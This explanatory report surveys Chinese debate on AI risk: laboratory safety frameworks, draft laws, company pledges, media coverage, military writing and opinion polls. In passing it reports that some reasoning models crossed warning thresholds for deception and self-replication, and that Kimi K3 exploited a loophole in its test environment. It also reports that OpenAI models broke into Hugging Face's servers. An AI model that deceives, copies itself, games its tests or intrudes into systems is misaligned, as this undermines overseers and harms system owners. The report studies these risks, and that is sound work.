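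The association's founding document is bilingual, and the Chinese text is as blunt as the English, though the founders handed the document out in Paris. Both versions refer to AI systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans" and say that the world needs ways to stop dangerous models from spreading and operating.

### Two state-backed laboratories

Two of the association's founding members, Shanghai AI Laboratory and BAAI, build large models with state support. Several members, including these two, already test models for safety, although Singer and colleagues caution that the quality of the tests is sometimes unclear.

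In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory published a risk management framework, written with Concordia AI, that sets two kinds of threshold for dangerous capabilities. Under the framework, developers should strengthen safeguards and limit release if a model crosses a "yellow line", and suspend development or deployment if it crosses a "red line". The laboratory then tested recent models for abilities such as self-replication, deception and cyberattack. None crossed a red line, but some reasoning models crossed the yellow line on self-replication or deception.

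Later that year its researchers and two partner institutions built PACEbench, a set of simulated hacking tasks. Concordia AI explains that earlier tests had often been too easy, so PACEbench required models to navigate networks of several machines, combine weaknesses and get past real defences. None of the seven models tested could get past a defence such as a web application firewall, and the researchers judged that AI did not yet pose a significant threat in real cyberattacks. That judgment was out of date by July 2026, when OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's servers. By then the laboratory had also released AgentDoG, a monitor for AI agents. According to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), it flags unsafe behaviour and identifies where the risk came from, how the agent failed and what harm could follow.

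BAAI is more prominent in the debate than in safety research. Its chairman, Huang Tiejun, has written about uncontrollable AI for years, and BAAI has worked with Singapore on red-teaming, or attacking a model to find its weaknesses. But the technical sections of five issues of Concordia's newsletter from spring 2025 to spring 2026 list six papers involving Shanghai AI Laboratory and none from BAAI. The comparison is rough because Concordia selects the papers and works closely with the Shanghai laboratory. Still, it suggests that a laboratory's leaders can warn about AI without making safety a large part of its research.

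### How urgent is loss of control?

State-linked experts also disagree about priorities. In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, published a 58-page report that ranked risks by severity, likelihood and technical maturity. Its researchers gave AGI-related loss of control a "medium-low priority". They thought loss of control would be very harmful but was unlikely soon and depended on immature technology. Data leaks by chatbots in certain industries ranked higher, at medium. The researchers still recommended monitoring loss of control and preparing for it.

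The ranking was more than one researcher's opinion. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI in his newsletter ChinAI, notes that the report's four authors had ties to CAICT, an industry alliance, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security. He had also noticed that CAICT's tests were getting narrower. The first version of its safety benchmark, in April 2024, covered "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", but an update in May 2025 reported only on hallucination, models' tendency to make things up.

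Lu Chuanying, an international relations scholar at Tongji University in Shanghai, had argued for nearly the opposite priority that February in a journal managed by the *People's Daily*. He wrote that national security agendas must include existential risks from AI, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*. He proposed an institution to coordinate government, industry and researchers on safety, and suggested the American AI Safety Institute as a possible model. In April he told Alibaba that existential risk was more critical than national and military security.

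Lu and the CAICT researchers could agree on the facts and still disagree about what to do, because they give different weight to a remote disaster. The choice affects which tests officials pay for. Both were addressing Chinese readers and neither was repeating a settled official line, so this is better evidence of real disagreement than the English-language interviews in the *Global Times*. The state can easily tolerate this disagreement, because neither side asked anyone to stop building AI.

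### The draft laws

China has no comprehensive AI law. In 2023 the State Council, China's cabinet, announced plans for one, and two groups of scholars wrote their own drafts. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences led one group, which published its first version that August. DigiChina translated it into English as *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law led the other group. Georgetown University translated its March 2024 draft as Zhang and Yang, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*.

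Concordia's Kwan Yee Ng compared the two drafts in a 2024 talk, *AI Policy in China*. Both contain provisions relevant to frontier safety and special requirements for systems above a certain size, and both exempt some open-source AI. The exemptions matter because many of China's strongest models are open. In May 2025 Zhang and a colleague proposed exempting developers only if they made no money from the model, published risk assessments and maintained safeguards against misuse.

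The drafts differ more in method. Zhou's draft would create a dedicated AI regulator and require licences for high-risk activities, while Zhang's draft would match the rules to the level of risk and supervise advanced systems more closely, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. AGORA's short summary, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024), notes that Zhang's draft pays special attention to "critical AI".

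Zhou's group added whistleblower protection in the third version of its draft, in March 2025. Article 70 would require companies to set up internal reporting systems and central government departments to open their own channels. It would forbid retaliation against people who report serious dangers or reveal that a company has deliberately distorted a safety assessment. AGORA's summary of Zhang's draft mentions compliance, supervision and penalties but not whistleblower protection, though the summary is only a few sentences long and could easily have left it out.

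Zhou went further in an essay in late 2025. He cited scientists' warnings that misaligned superintelligence could threaten human survival, and proposed a legal "safety valve" that would let the State Council, under strict criteria, temporarily suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk systems. Although Zhou is a scholar at a state academy and was writing in a Chinese journal, his proposal comes close to the power to stop AI that Beijing has declined to endorse. But it would leave the decision entirely with the state, and Zhou acknowledged that China's lawyers had not agreed that the country needed a comprehensive law.

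The government meanwhile became less committed to the idea, then more so. Its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 listed a draft AI Law as in preparation, but the 2025 plan included only "legislative work for the healthy development of AI". Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* (2025) quotes Zhang as seeing a change of approach rather than a retreat, with small, targeted rules first and a comprehensive law later.

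The argument grew livelier in 2026. In April, law scholars at Nanjing University published a third draft, only 13 pages long, that would set out principles and leave the details to later rules. Its prohibitions all concern human misuse of AI, such as for terrorism or large-scale unlawful surveillance. The same month, two articles in state media argued against a unified law, one on the ground that conditions were "not ripe". In May, the State Council's annual plan called for faster work on comprehensive legislation. Zhi Zhenfeng, who works at the same institute as Zhou, told *Legal Daily* in July that China should continue with separate rules for each field until it understood AI better, and that any law should give prominence to encouraging innovation.

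A fourth draft, from Zhejiang University, followed in October. Scholars told the business magazine Caixin that it protected users' rights and addressed companies' complaints about duplicated compliance work, too many approvals and heavy burdens on small firms. That month *Procuratorate Daily*, the prosecutors' newspaper, described a rough consensus among scholars that China should neither attempt one all-embracing law nor leave the technology unregulated. On November 3 an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said that China would speed up work on a "basic, comprehensive" law and create safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, Caixin reported.

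Some scholars kept proposing a comprehensive law while the government was in no hurry for one, and others opposed it. This is consistent with bounded debate. The scholars' influence on the question of catastrophe is harder to see. The government has published no draft after more than three years, so nobody knows whether Zhou's safety valve or whistleblower clause will survive.

### What the companies promised

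Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), endorsed a set of AI Safety Commitments on December 24, 2024. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which the industry ministry guides, organised the pledge with CAICT. The companies promised to fund dedicated safety teams, red-team their models, protect data and infrastructure, be more transparent and research frontier safety.

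The pledge resembles one that a group of mostly Western companies had made at a summit in Seoul that May, and some of the wording is identical. The main difference is that the Seoul signatories also agreed to define levels of risk they would not accept, and to say what they would do if a model reached them. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, suggests that such limits may have looked too restrictive when Beijing wanted to show that it welcomed AI. He also notes that the alliance's earlier voluntary pledges, in 2019 and 2020, became the basis for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A Chinese company might therefore reasonably treat the 2024 pledge as a preview of regulation.

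There is little evidence that signatories have complied with the pledge. CAICT asked them to send it details of their safety teams and test data by March 15, 2025, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), but the pledge had no means of enforcement. In April 2025, Alibaba published an unusually detailed account of its safety work, written with a state standards institute. The account described automated attacks on Alibaba's own models, filters for questions and answers, and a library of approved replies. Most of this work was meant to satisfy Chinese regulations, and Alibaba did not discuss catastrophic risk.

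Eleven months after the pledge, CAICT published its own test results for 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, which had all signed it. Non-experts could get working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and the models resisted requests to rewrite code maliciously only 53.7 percent of the time. CAICT rated two models high risk and nine medium. The tests covered misuse, not loss of control, on which Concordia had found no improvement by May 2026.

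### Ten of the seventeen

Alex Colville of the China Media Project made a more basic objection in July 2025. Western analysts had read the pledge as a sign that Chinese companies shared their fears of catastrophe. Colville found that ten of the 17 companies had also contributed to new national standards on generative AI, which put political content first and took effect that November. The standards are officially "recommended", but Concordia explains that companies can't register a service without showing they have followed them.

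| | Safety commitments, December 2024 | National standards, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Force | Voluntary, with no enforcement | "Recommended", but required in practice |
| Main concern | Safety of advanced models, data and infrastructure | 31 risks, beginning with violations of "core socialist values" |
| Testing | Red-teaming, with details left to companies | At least 2,000 test questions, updated monthly |
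| Frontier risk | A promise to do research | None, after drafters removed a reference to it |

A set of sample questions, partly written by a body that helped draft the standards, shows what the political tests involve. It classes advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, and Taiwan's democratisation as a threat to national unity. Colville then asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. DeepSeek's and Zhipu's models named none and praised the government's work instead. Alibaba's suggested some, along with official initiatives.

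Colville concludes that the companies probably understood "AI safety" in the pledge as a Party-led project centred on political security. His evidence shows that nobody should take a Chinese company's signature on a pledge about *anquan* as agreement with Western safety researchers, but it does not show that the companies or their scientists have no interest in catastrophic risk. The companies need the regulator's approval to launch a product in China, so they would have good reason to help write its standards whatever they thought about AI escaping control. Colville also notes that two scientists who contributed to the standards had co-written a paper on international AI safety with Singer and Sheehan, so people can evidently work on both meanings of *anquan*.

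Chinese officials were more willing to discuss loss of control in voluntary documents than in rules companies had to follow. In February 2024, the national cybersecurity standards committee advised developers to watch for deception, self-replication and help with building weapons. Its drafters removed this advice that May when they turned the document into a binding national standard, and did not restore it in the final version. Yet that September, the same committee described loss of control at length in its voluntary framework.

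This could still change. The committee's plans from January 2025 include future standards on loss of control, and in spring 2026 it proposed eight new standards for AI agents. Ng argued in 2024 that regulators could also use the existing registration system for frontier risks, by requiring companies to test, for example, whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon.

### What executives say, and why they say so little

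Chinese executives differ about how far AI will go. Robin Li, the chief executive of Baidu, told a technology conference in Paris in May 2024 that AGI was more than ten years away. *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Fu, 2025) reports that he had already called developing one foundation model after another "a tremendous waste of social resources". Baidu had a large model of its own and wanted others to build applications on it, so this complaint also served its commercial interests. But such doubts are acceptable in official circles as well. Fu quotes the chief engineer of the internet regulator as saying that large models were still some way from being useful production tools.

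Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, is at the other end of the range. In a rare interview in 2024, he called AGI his company's destination and said he expected it within his lifetime. He has said little in public about the dangers, although he co-authored a recent DeepSeek paper warning that the behaviour of AI agents can be "untrustworthy". In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke (2026) cites this as a sign that Chinese companies know about the problem. The warning may be weak evidence of that, since an agent with no goals of its own can still be untrustworthy because it makes mistakes.

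Huawei's Eric Xu wanted Chinese laboratories to speed up until they could "also feel the risks", though he accepted that they would need to find a balance. His premise that they could not yet feel the risks already looks doubtful. Thorbecke reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, exploited a loophole in its test environment during cybersecurity testing by an American firm.

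None of these men has campaigned on AI risk as some American executives have. Yaqiu Wang, a human rights researcher, argues in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (2026) that Chinese founders have learned to leave the large questions to the state. Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised financial regulators and then, by Wang's account, disappeared from public view for five years. More recently, the authorities barred executives of Manus, a Chinese AI company, from leaving the country while investigating its sale to Meta, and eventually blocked the deal on national security grounds. When asked why he builds humanoid robots, Wang Xingxing of the robot maker Unitree always says that it makes money.

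Fear probably explains much of this silence, but in neither case did the state punish someone for warning about AI. Ma had attacked regulators, and Manus had tried to sell itself to an American company. Both cases show that a founder who looks independent of the state is in danger, whatever the subject. A founder who worried about losing control of AI would therefore have reason to say so in a technical paper, as Liang did, and to avoid telling the government what to do about it.

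## What samples of media, military writing and public opinion show

Much of what foreigners know about Chinese views of AI risk comes from people whom an analyst or translator picked out. To take a sample, a researcher instead chooses a set of articles, journals or people before counting what is there. Several samples cover part of Chinese opinion about loss of control and help to show how typical the prominent scientists are, though none is conclusive.

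### Western warnings in Chinese media

Calvin Duff collected mainland Chinese coverage of four Western essays during a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. The results appeared in May 2026 in AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026). All four essays predict superintelligence within a few years, and all four discuss rivalry between the United States and China:

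- "Situational Awareness", by Leopold Aschenbrenner, argues that America should keep its lead through a government project like the one that built the atomic bomb (13 Chinese sources).
- "Superintelligence Strategy", by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states may deter one another from building superintelligence (six sources).
- "AI 2027", by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes a race between the two countries (more than 20 sources).
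- "The Adolescence of Technology", by Dario Amodei, sets out the main risks of powerful AI and treats the Communist Party as one of them (more than 20 sources).

Most coverage came from technology and finance outlets and from accounts on the messaging service WeChat. State-affiliated organisations discussed the essays less. The Paper, a state media outlet, covered two of them, and a state-backed think tank discussed a third. Most items had between 1,000 and 100,000 views. Duff estimates that coverage of "AI 2027" and of Amodei's essay each reached more than a million readers.

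In 85 percent of the 61 sources, the writers took no position on the essay's claims. They mostly summarised the arguments faithfully, including those about losing control. Some readers were alarmed. One user of Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, compared humanity to passengers discussing dinner after the front of their car has gone over a cliff.

The writers relayed the material about China much less faithfully. Only 43 percent of the sources mentioned US-China competition, usually in passing. The share was 60 percent among sources covering "AI 2027" but 18 percent among those covering Amodei's essay, which criticises the Chinese Communist Party directly. A headhunting firm's translation turned "CCP" into "large state entities". Wall Street News, a Chinese financial outlet, published nearly all of Amodei's essay but left out the paragraph that singled out the Party as a threat.

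Duff thinks writers and editors probably made these cuts themselves. The original essays are freely accessible in mainland China, and some writers did discuss the passages about China, which would be odd if officials had ordered everyone to avoid them. Duff also suggests that Chinese readers are more interested in new technology than in geopolitics. That might explain why a short summary skips the rivalry, but not why somebody would translate almost a whole essay and drop the one paragraph about the Party.

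AI Frontiers also reports Duff's broader conclusion that the state had no coherent narrative about transformative AI. This is plausible for the period, but the evidence is indirect. Writers who have learned what to avoid don't need instructions, so the state could exert a good deal of control without visible orders. The study also predates Xi's July speech and the official attack on Amodei's proposal in September. In January, a popular WeChat account called Amodei "gentle and elegant", even though he already supported chip controls. By September, the *Global Times* was calling another of his essays a Cold War playbook.

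Duff looked for articles about four essays, so the sample also leaves out outlets that ignored them and any articles that censors had already deleted. A neutral summary shows that its writer thought the subject would interest readers, but not that the writer believed the warning. The study is good evidence that loss of control is an ordinary topic in Chinese technology media, but weaker evidence of a debate, because most of the writers did not argue a position.

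### What translators choose

Jeffrey Ding's newsletter ChinAI translates arguments that Chinese authors wrote for Chinese readers. An issue from early 2026, *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, translates a report from CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank. CAICT researchers and the company Ant Group tested DeepSeek's R1 model and found that 6 percent of its reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories, which they called a new kind of "content security" risk. They also reported that one Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 produced three times as much harmful content when testers tried to trick it. State-linked researchers thus published unflattering results about Chinese models in Chinese, although they did not name most of the models.

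In the same issue, Ding withdrew his earlier finding that CAICT's safety tests were getting narrower, because he had missed its detailed tests of coding models. The correction is only partial here, since the coding tests do not replace CAICT's earlier tests for "appeal for power". His error shows that even a careful reader can easily mistake the part of the Chinese literature he has seen for the whole.

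Ding's readers voted for the topic of that issue, so their interests partly determined which Chinese document reached English speakers. Two other collections from 2024 show how much such choices matter. In *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) set out to find statements that acknowledged extreme risks, searching in Chinese for terms such as "existential risk" and "alignment". They found computer scientists at Peking University who wrote that an intelligence explosion would be catastrophic by default, and a network security specialist, Fang Binxing, who warned in 2020 of autonomous systems that might harm people to protect themselves. Wasil and Durgin say that their method was neither systematic nor comprehensive, and they describe the Chinese scholars who worry about existential risk as an influential minority.

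*Chinese Assessments of AI*, by Arcesati and Creemers, discussed four translated documents from the other collection, written by officials, a ministry think tank and academics. The dangers it drew from them were politically undesirable content, data leaks, unemployment, foreign manipulation of public opinion and an American monopoly on the best models, but not AI escaping human control. Depending on which collection they read, readers might think that Chinese experts were preoccupied with catastrophe or had never considered it.

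### Military journals

Military writers have less reason than civilian scientists to please a foreign audience, and their journals are mostly in Chinese. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) examines 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 about AI and the future of war. Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles to using the technology. Writers from the People's Liberation Army (PLA) or its academies wrote 20 of these, and people in the defence industry wrote 16.

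The authors expected AI to help China catch up with the American military, but many of them did not trust it. They complained that nobody could explain how neural networks reached their conclusions, that AI was fragile outside the conditions it was trained in, and that enemies could deceive it. Most of those Bresnick cites thought that AI and related technologies could make wars more likely or harder to contain. Some feared that faulty algorithms would raise false alarms, or that unreliable AI in nuclear command or early warning systems would cause a crisis. At least one author explicitly urged caution in applying military AI, but the group as a whole favoured developing AI weapons.

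Loss of control over AI is a minor concern in this literature. Of the 20 examples Bresnick lists of concerns about trustworthiness, eight are about explaining what a system does and two are about controlling it. One of those two is close to the civilian scientists' fear, warning that humans might not be able to control AI totally and that this could endanger society. More often, the fear was that a war would get out of control. Bresnick's *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?*, published by CSET, describes experts who feared "rapid, uncontrollable" escalation, possibly to nuclear weapons. AI with no goals of its own could cause this simply by making mistakes quickly.

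A newer study found much less. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed more than 100 journal articles and news pieces from January 2024 to July 2025 for RAND, an American research organisation. The journal articles were mainly about speeding up "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to striking it. PLA authors worried about scarce data, poorly trained officers, hidden backdoors, hallucinations and commanders who would see only what an algorithm showed them. The reviewers found little about "uncontrolled AI agency", escalation or the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

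These findings do not show that Chinese officers stopped worrying after 2022. Bresnick selected articles about obstacles, whereas many of RAND's 16 journals are technical, with titles such as *Tactical Missile Technology* and *Communication Countermeasures*. An engineer writing about radar interference has no reason to discuss whether AI might seek power. The RAND team also had to rely on abstracts or summaries when journals did not put full texts online. The team did find one group of authors, at the National University of Defense Technology, who warned that autonomous weapons could start an arms race and make intervention easier. They attributed the danger to a "hegemonic country", which in Chinese official language usually means the United States.

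Wang and colleagues could not tell why PLA researchers are silent on these subjects. The researchers may be uninterested, may discuss them only in classified journals, or may leave them to civilians. Bresnick adds that self-censorship and deleted publications could distort any sample of this kind. He treated authors' recommendations as indirect criticism of the PLA, because criticising it openly can damage a career.

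Defence experts' worries about military AI have not stopped the PLA from seeking to buy it. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on thousands of procurement requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, covering technology for command, intelligence, cyber operations and targeting, among other uses. Defence experts can evidently discuss the dangers of military AI among themselves, but these studies show no sign that such discussion has slowed its adoption.

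### What the censors delete

Human rights researcher Yaqiu Wang thinks outsiders misread the calm around AI in China, which she attributes to "control, not consent". Part of her evidence is that the state censored articles in which writers urged the government to allow foreign AI tools, asked whether China was becoming an "AI island" cut off from the world, or warned that AI would lower the quality of creative work. Censors have also removed posts about crashes involving self-driving cars.

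Her most serious case is that of Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University. In 2019 Lao criticised facial recognition in Beijing's subway. More recently she warned that mass data collection and a proposed national internet identity system would greatly expand the state's control over people's lives. The authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account, and state media attacked her. Lao had the same kind of post as many of the scientists who warn about superintelligence, and at the same university as Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, but her academic standing did not protect her when she criticised surveillance.

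None of these cases concerns extinction or AI escaping human control. Lao wrote about the state's own use of technology, those who wrote about foreign tools questioned its policy, and the posts about crashes embarrassed an industry it promotes. The same boundary appears in Duff's sample, where editors kept the passages about uncontrollable machines and cut the ones about the Party. The DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu also stopped there when he broke off his passage about communism.

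The lack of a known case is only moderate evidence that the state tolerates such warnings. Deleted posts often leave no trace, and foreign researchers are more likely to notice the silencing of a prominent professor than of an unknown blogger. The boundary also removes a large part of the subject from debate. Western writers on AI risk worry both about disobedient AI and about governments using obedient AI to make their power permanent. Chinese writers can discuss disobedient AI in detail, but they can discuss the danger from governments only in general terms or in relation to other countries.

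Wang's second argument, which does not depend on deleted posts, is that people in China have no independent group that could turn complaints about AI into a campaign. The government has crushed independent organisations and imprisoned human rights lawyers since Xi took power in 2012. In the United States, by contrast, digital rights groups, unions, environmentalists and parents' organisations put pressure on AI companies, and some of them sue. People in China can still complain online about scams or lost jobs, and a court recently ruled that a company could not dismiss a worker on the ground that AI had taken over his job.

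Restrictions on organising limit the influence of China's debate about AI risk more than its candour. A Chinese scientist can say that superintelligence might kill everyone, and a million people can read a similar warning on WeChat. But anyone who tried to organise those readers to oppose a new data centre or demand a pause in AI development would be doing something the party-state has suppressed in other fields, even if it had no objection to the opinion.

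### What the polls measured

Polls seem to show the Chinese public is unusually happy with AI. In a 47-country survey by the accounting firm KPMG, 69 percent of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, against 35 percent in the United States. The state news agency Xinhua publicised the 69 percent figure in *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (September 2026), and attributed this optimism to everyday benefits, legal safeguards and a society used to rapid change.

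The polling company Ipsos has found even more optimism with a slightly different question, which asks whether products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. The share of people in China who agreed rose by nine percentage points between 2022 and 2025 and now exceeds 85 percent, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

These questions do not cover loss of control, and a person who thinks AI is very useful today could still expect it to end badly. The most detailed survey on the longer-term danger is Corvino and Li (2024), published in *Survey*. In April 2024, 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities responded through online forums open only to each university's students.

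| Poll | Question | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos, 2022 | Do AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks? | 78% yes | 35% yes |
| KPMG, 47 countries | Do AI's benefits outweigh its risks? | 69% yes | 35% yes |
| Corvino and Li, elite students, 2024 | Will AI do more good than harm for society? | 80% agreed | No matching figure |
| Corvino and Li, with a 2023 YouGov poll | Could AI threaten the human race? | 17% agreed | 44% thought it very or somewhat likely |
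| Corvino and Li, with a 2023 YouGov poll | Should the world pause large AI systems for six months? | 35% agreed | 58–61% agreed |

The students ranked misaligned AI last among likely causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. American adults also ranked AI last when the research group Rethink Priorities asked them a nearly identical question, so the students' ranking is not very distinctive. The gap between the two groups on whether AI could threaten humanity is more informative, though the Americans were asked how likely the threat was and the students were asked how worried they were. The students also came from only two elite universities, so their answers are a poor guide to opinion across China.

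When the students ranked the risks of AI itself, however, existential risk received the second-highest number of first-choice votes, and more than a third of the students supported a pause. A poll by Zeng Yi's Center for Long-Term AI had found similar support, with 27 percent wanting to pause systems more powerful than GPT-4 and almost 6 percent wanting to pause research on all large models. So a sizeable minority supported a pause, which no Chinese expert quoted in the reports on the slowdown dispute of late 2026 would endorse.

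No published poll of the Chinese public from 2025 or 2026 appears to cover loss of control over AI. The surveys from those years are mostly about usefulness, trust and work. In August 2026, China News Service reported on a survey by Tencent and Fudan University in which 62 percent of respondents feared that people who understood AI better would replace them, while a smaller share feared that AI itself would.

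That fear fits Zilan Qian's argument in Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* that enthusiasm and anxiety can produce the same poll answer. State companies had laid off more than 24 million workers by the end of 1999, and many Chinese people learned from this that people who miss a new opportunity don't get a second chance. Somebody who calls AI beneficial may be excited about it, or may think it inevitable and fear falling behind, and most polls do not distinguish between the two.

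### Would people tell a pollster the truth?

Respondents in China may also hide their views for fear that officials will see them. Political scientists measure this with list experiments, in which they divide people at random into two groups. The first group sees several harmless statements, and the second sees the same statements plus a sensitive one. Each person reports only how many statements they agree with, so nobody has to reveal an opinion on any single statement. If the second group's average is higher by 0.6, about 60 percent of people agree with the sensitive statement.

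Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick ran such experiments for *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024). About 90 percent of their respondents supported the Party when asked directly, but the lists put support at 50 to 70 percent. If people exaggerated their optimism about AI by the same 20 to 40 points, KPMG's 69 percent would fall to between 29 and 49 percent. The American figure of 35 percent is within that range, so the difference between the countries could disappear.

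A bias that large is unlikely, because saying that AI is risky is much less dangerous than saying that one opposes the Party. The students even ranked surveillance and loss of privacy as the most worrying risk of AI, although they had to supply their WeChat IDs to receive a small payment. People trying to please the security services would be unlikely to give that answer. Respondents were also willing to criticize AI to a state broadcaster in 2018. *The increasing use of artificial intelligence is stoking privacy concerns in China* (Soo, 2018) reported that 76.3 percent of 8,000 people surveyed by China Central Television and Tencent saw some forms of AI as a threat to their privacy.

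Readers on the forum LessWrong worried about the ID requirement when they discussed *Survey*. One of the researchers replied that nobody had interfered with the work and that the students they met seemed amused rather than nervous, but admitted that this was only an anecdote. Corvino and Li were most cautious about the two questions that touched on politics. The majority answers to both matched the government's preferences: 85 percent of students wanted the government to regulate AI, and 61 percent doubted that AI would be safe without cooperation between China and the United States.

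Respondents' low fear of extinction is harder to explain as obedience, since in April 2024 the government had not yet taken a clear position on that danger. In The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), Lily Kuo suggests that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down, blacking out the internet and arresting those responsible. Someone who trusts the state to do that could sincerely tell a pollster that AI will not escape human control.

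Fear of contradicting the government could affect a survey differently today. It might lead more respondents to say they worry about losing control of AI, a concern Xi Jinping voiced in July 2026, and fewer to say they want a pause, which the government has opposed since September.
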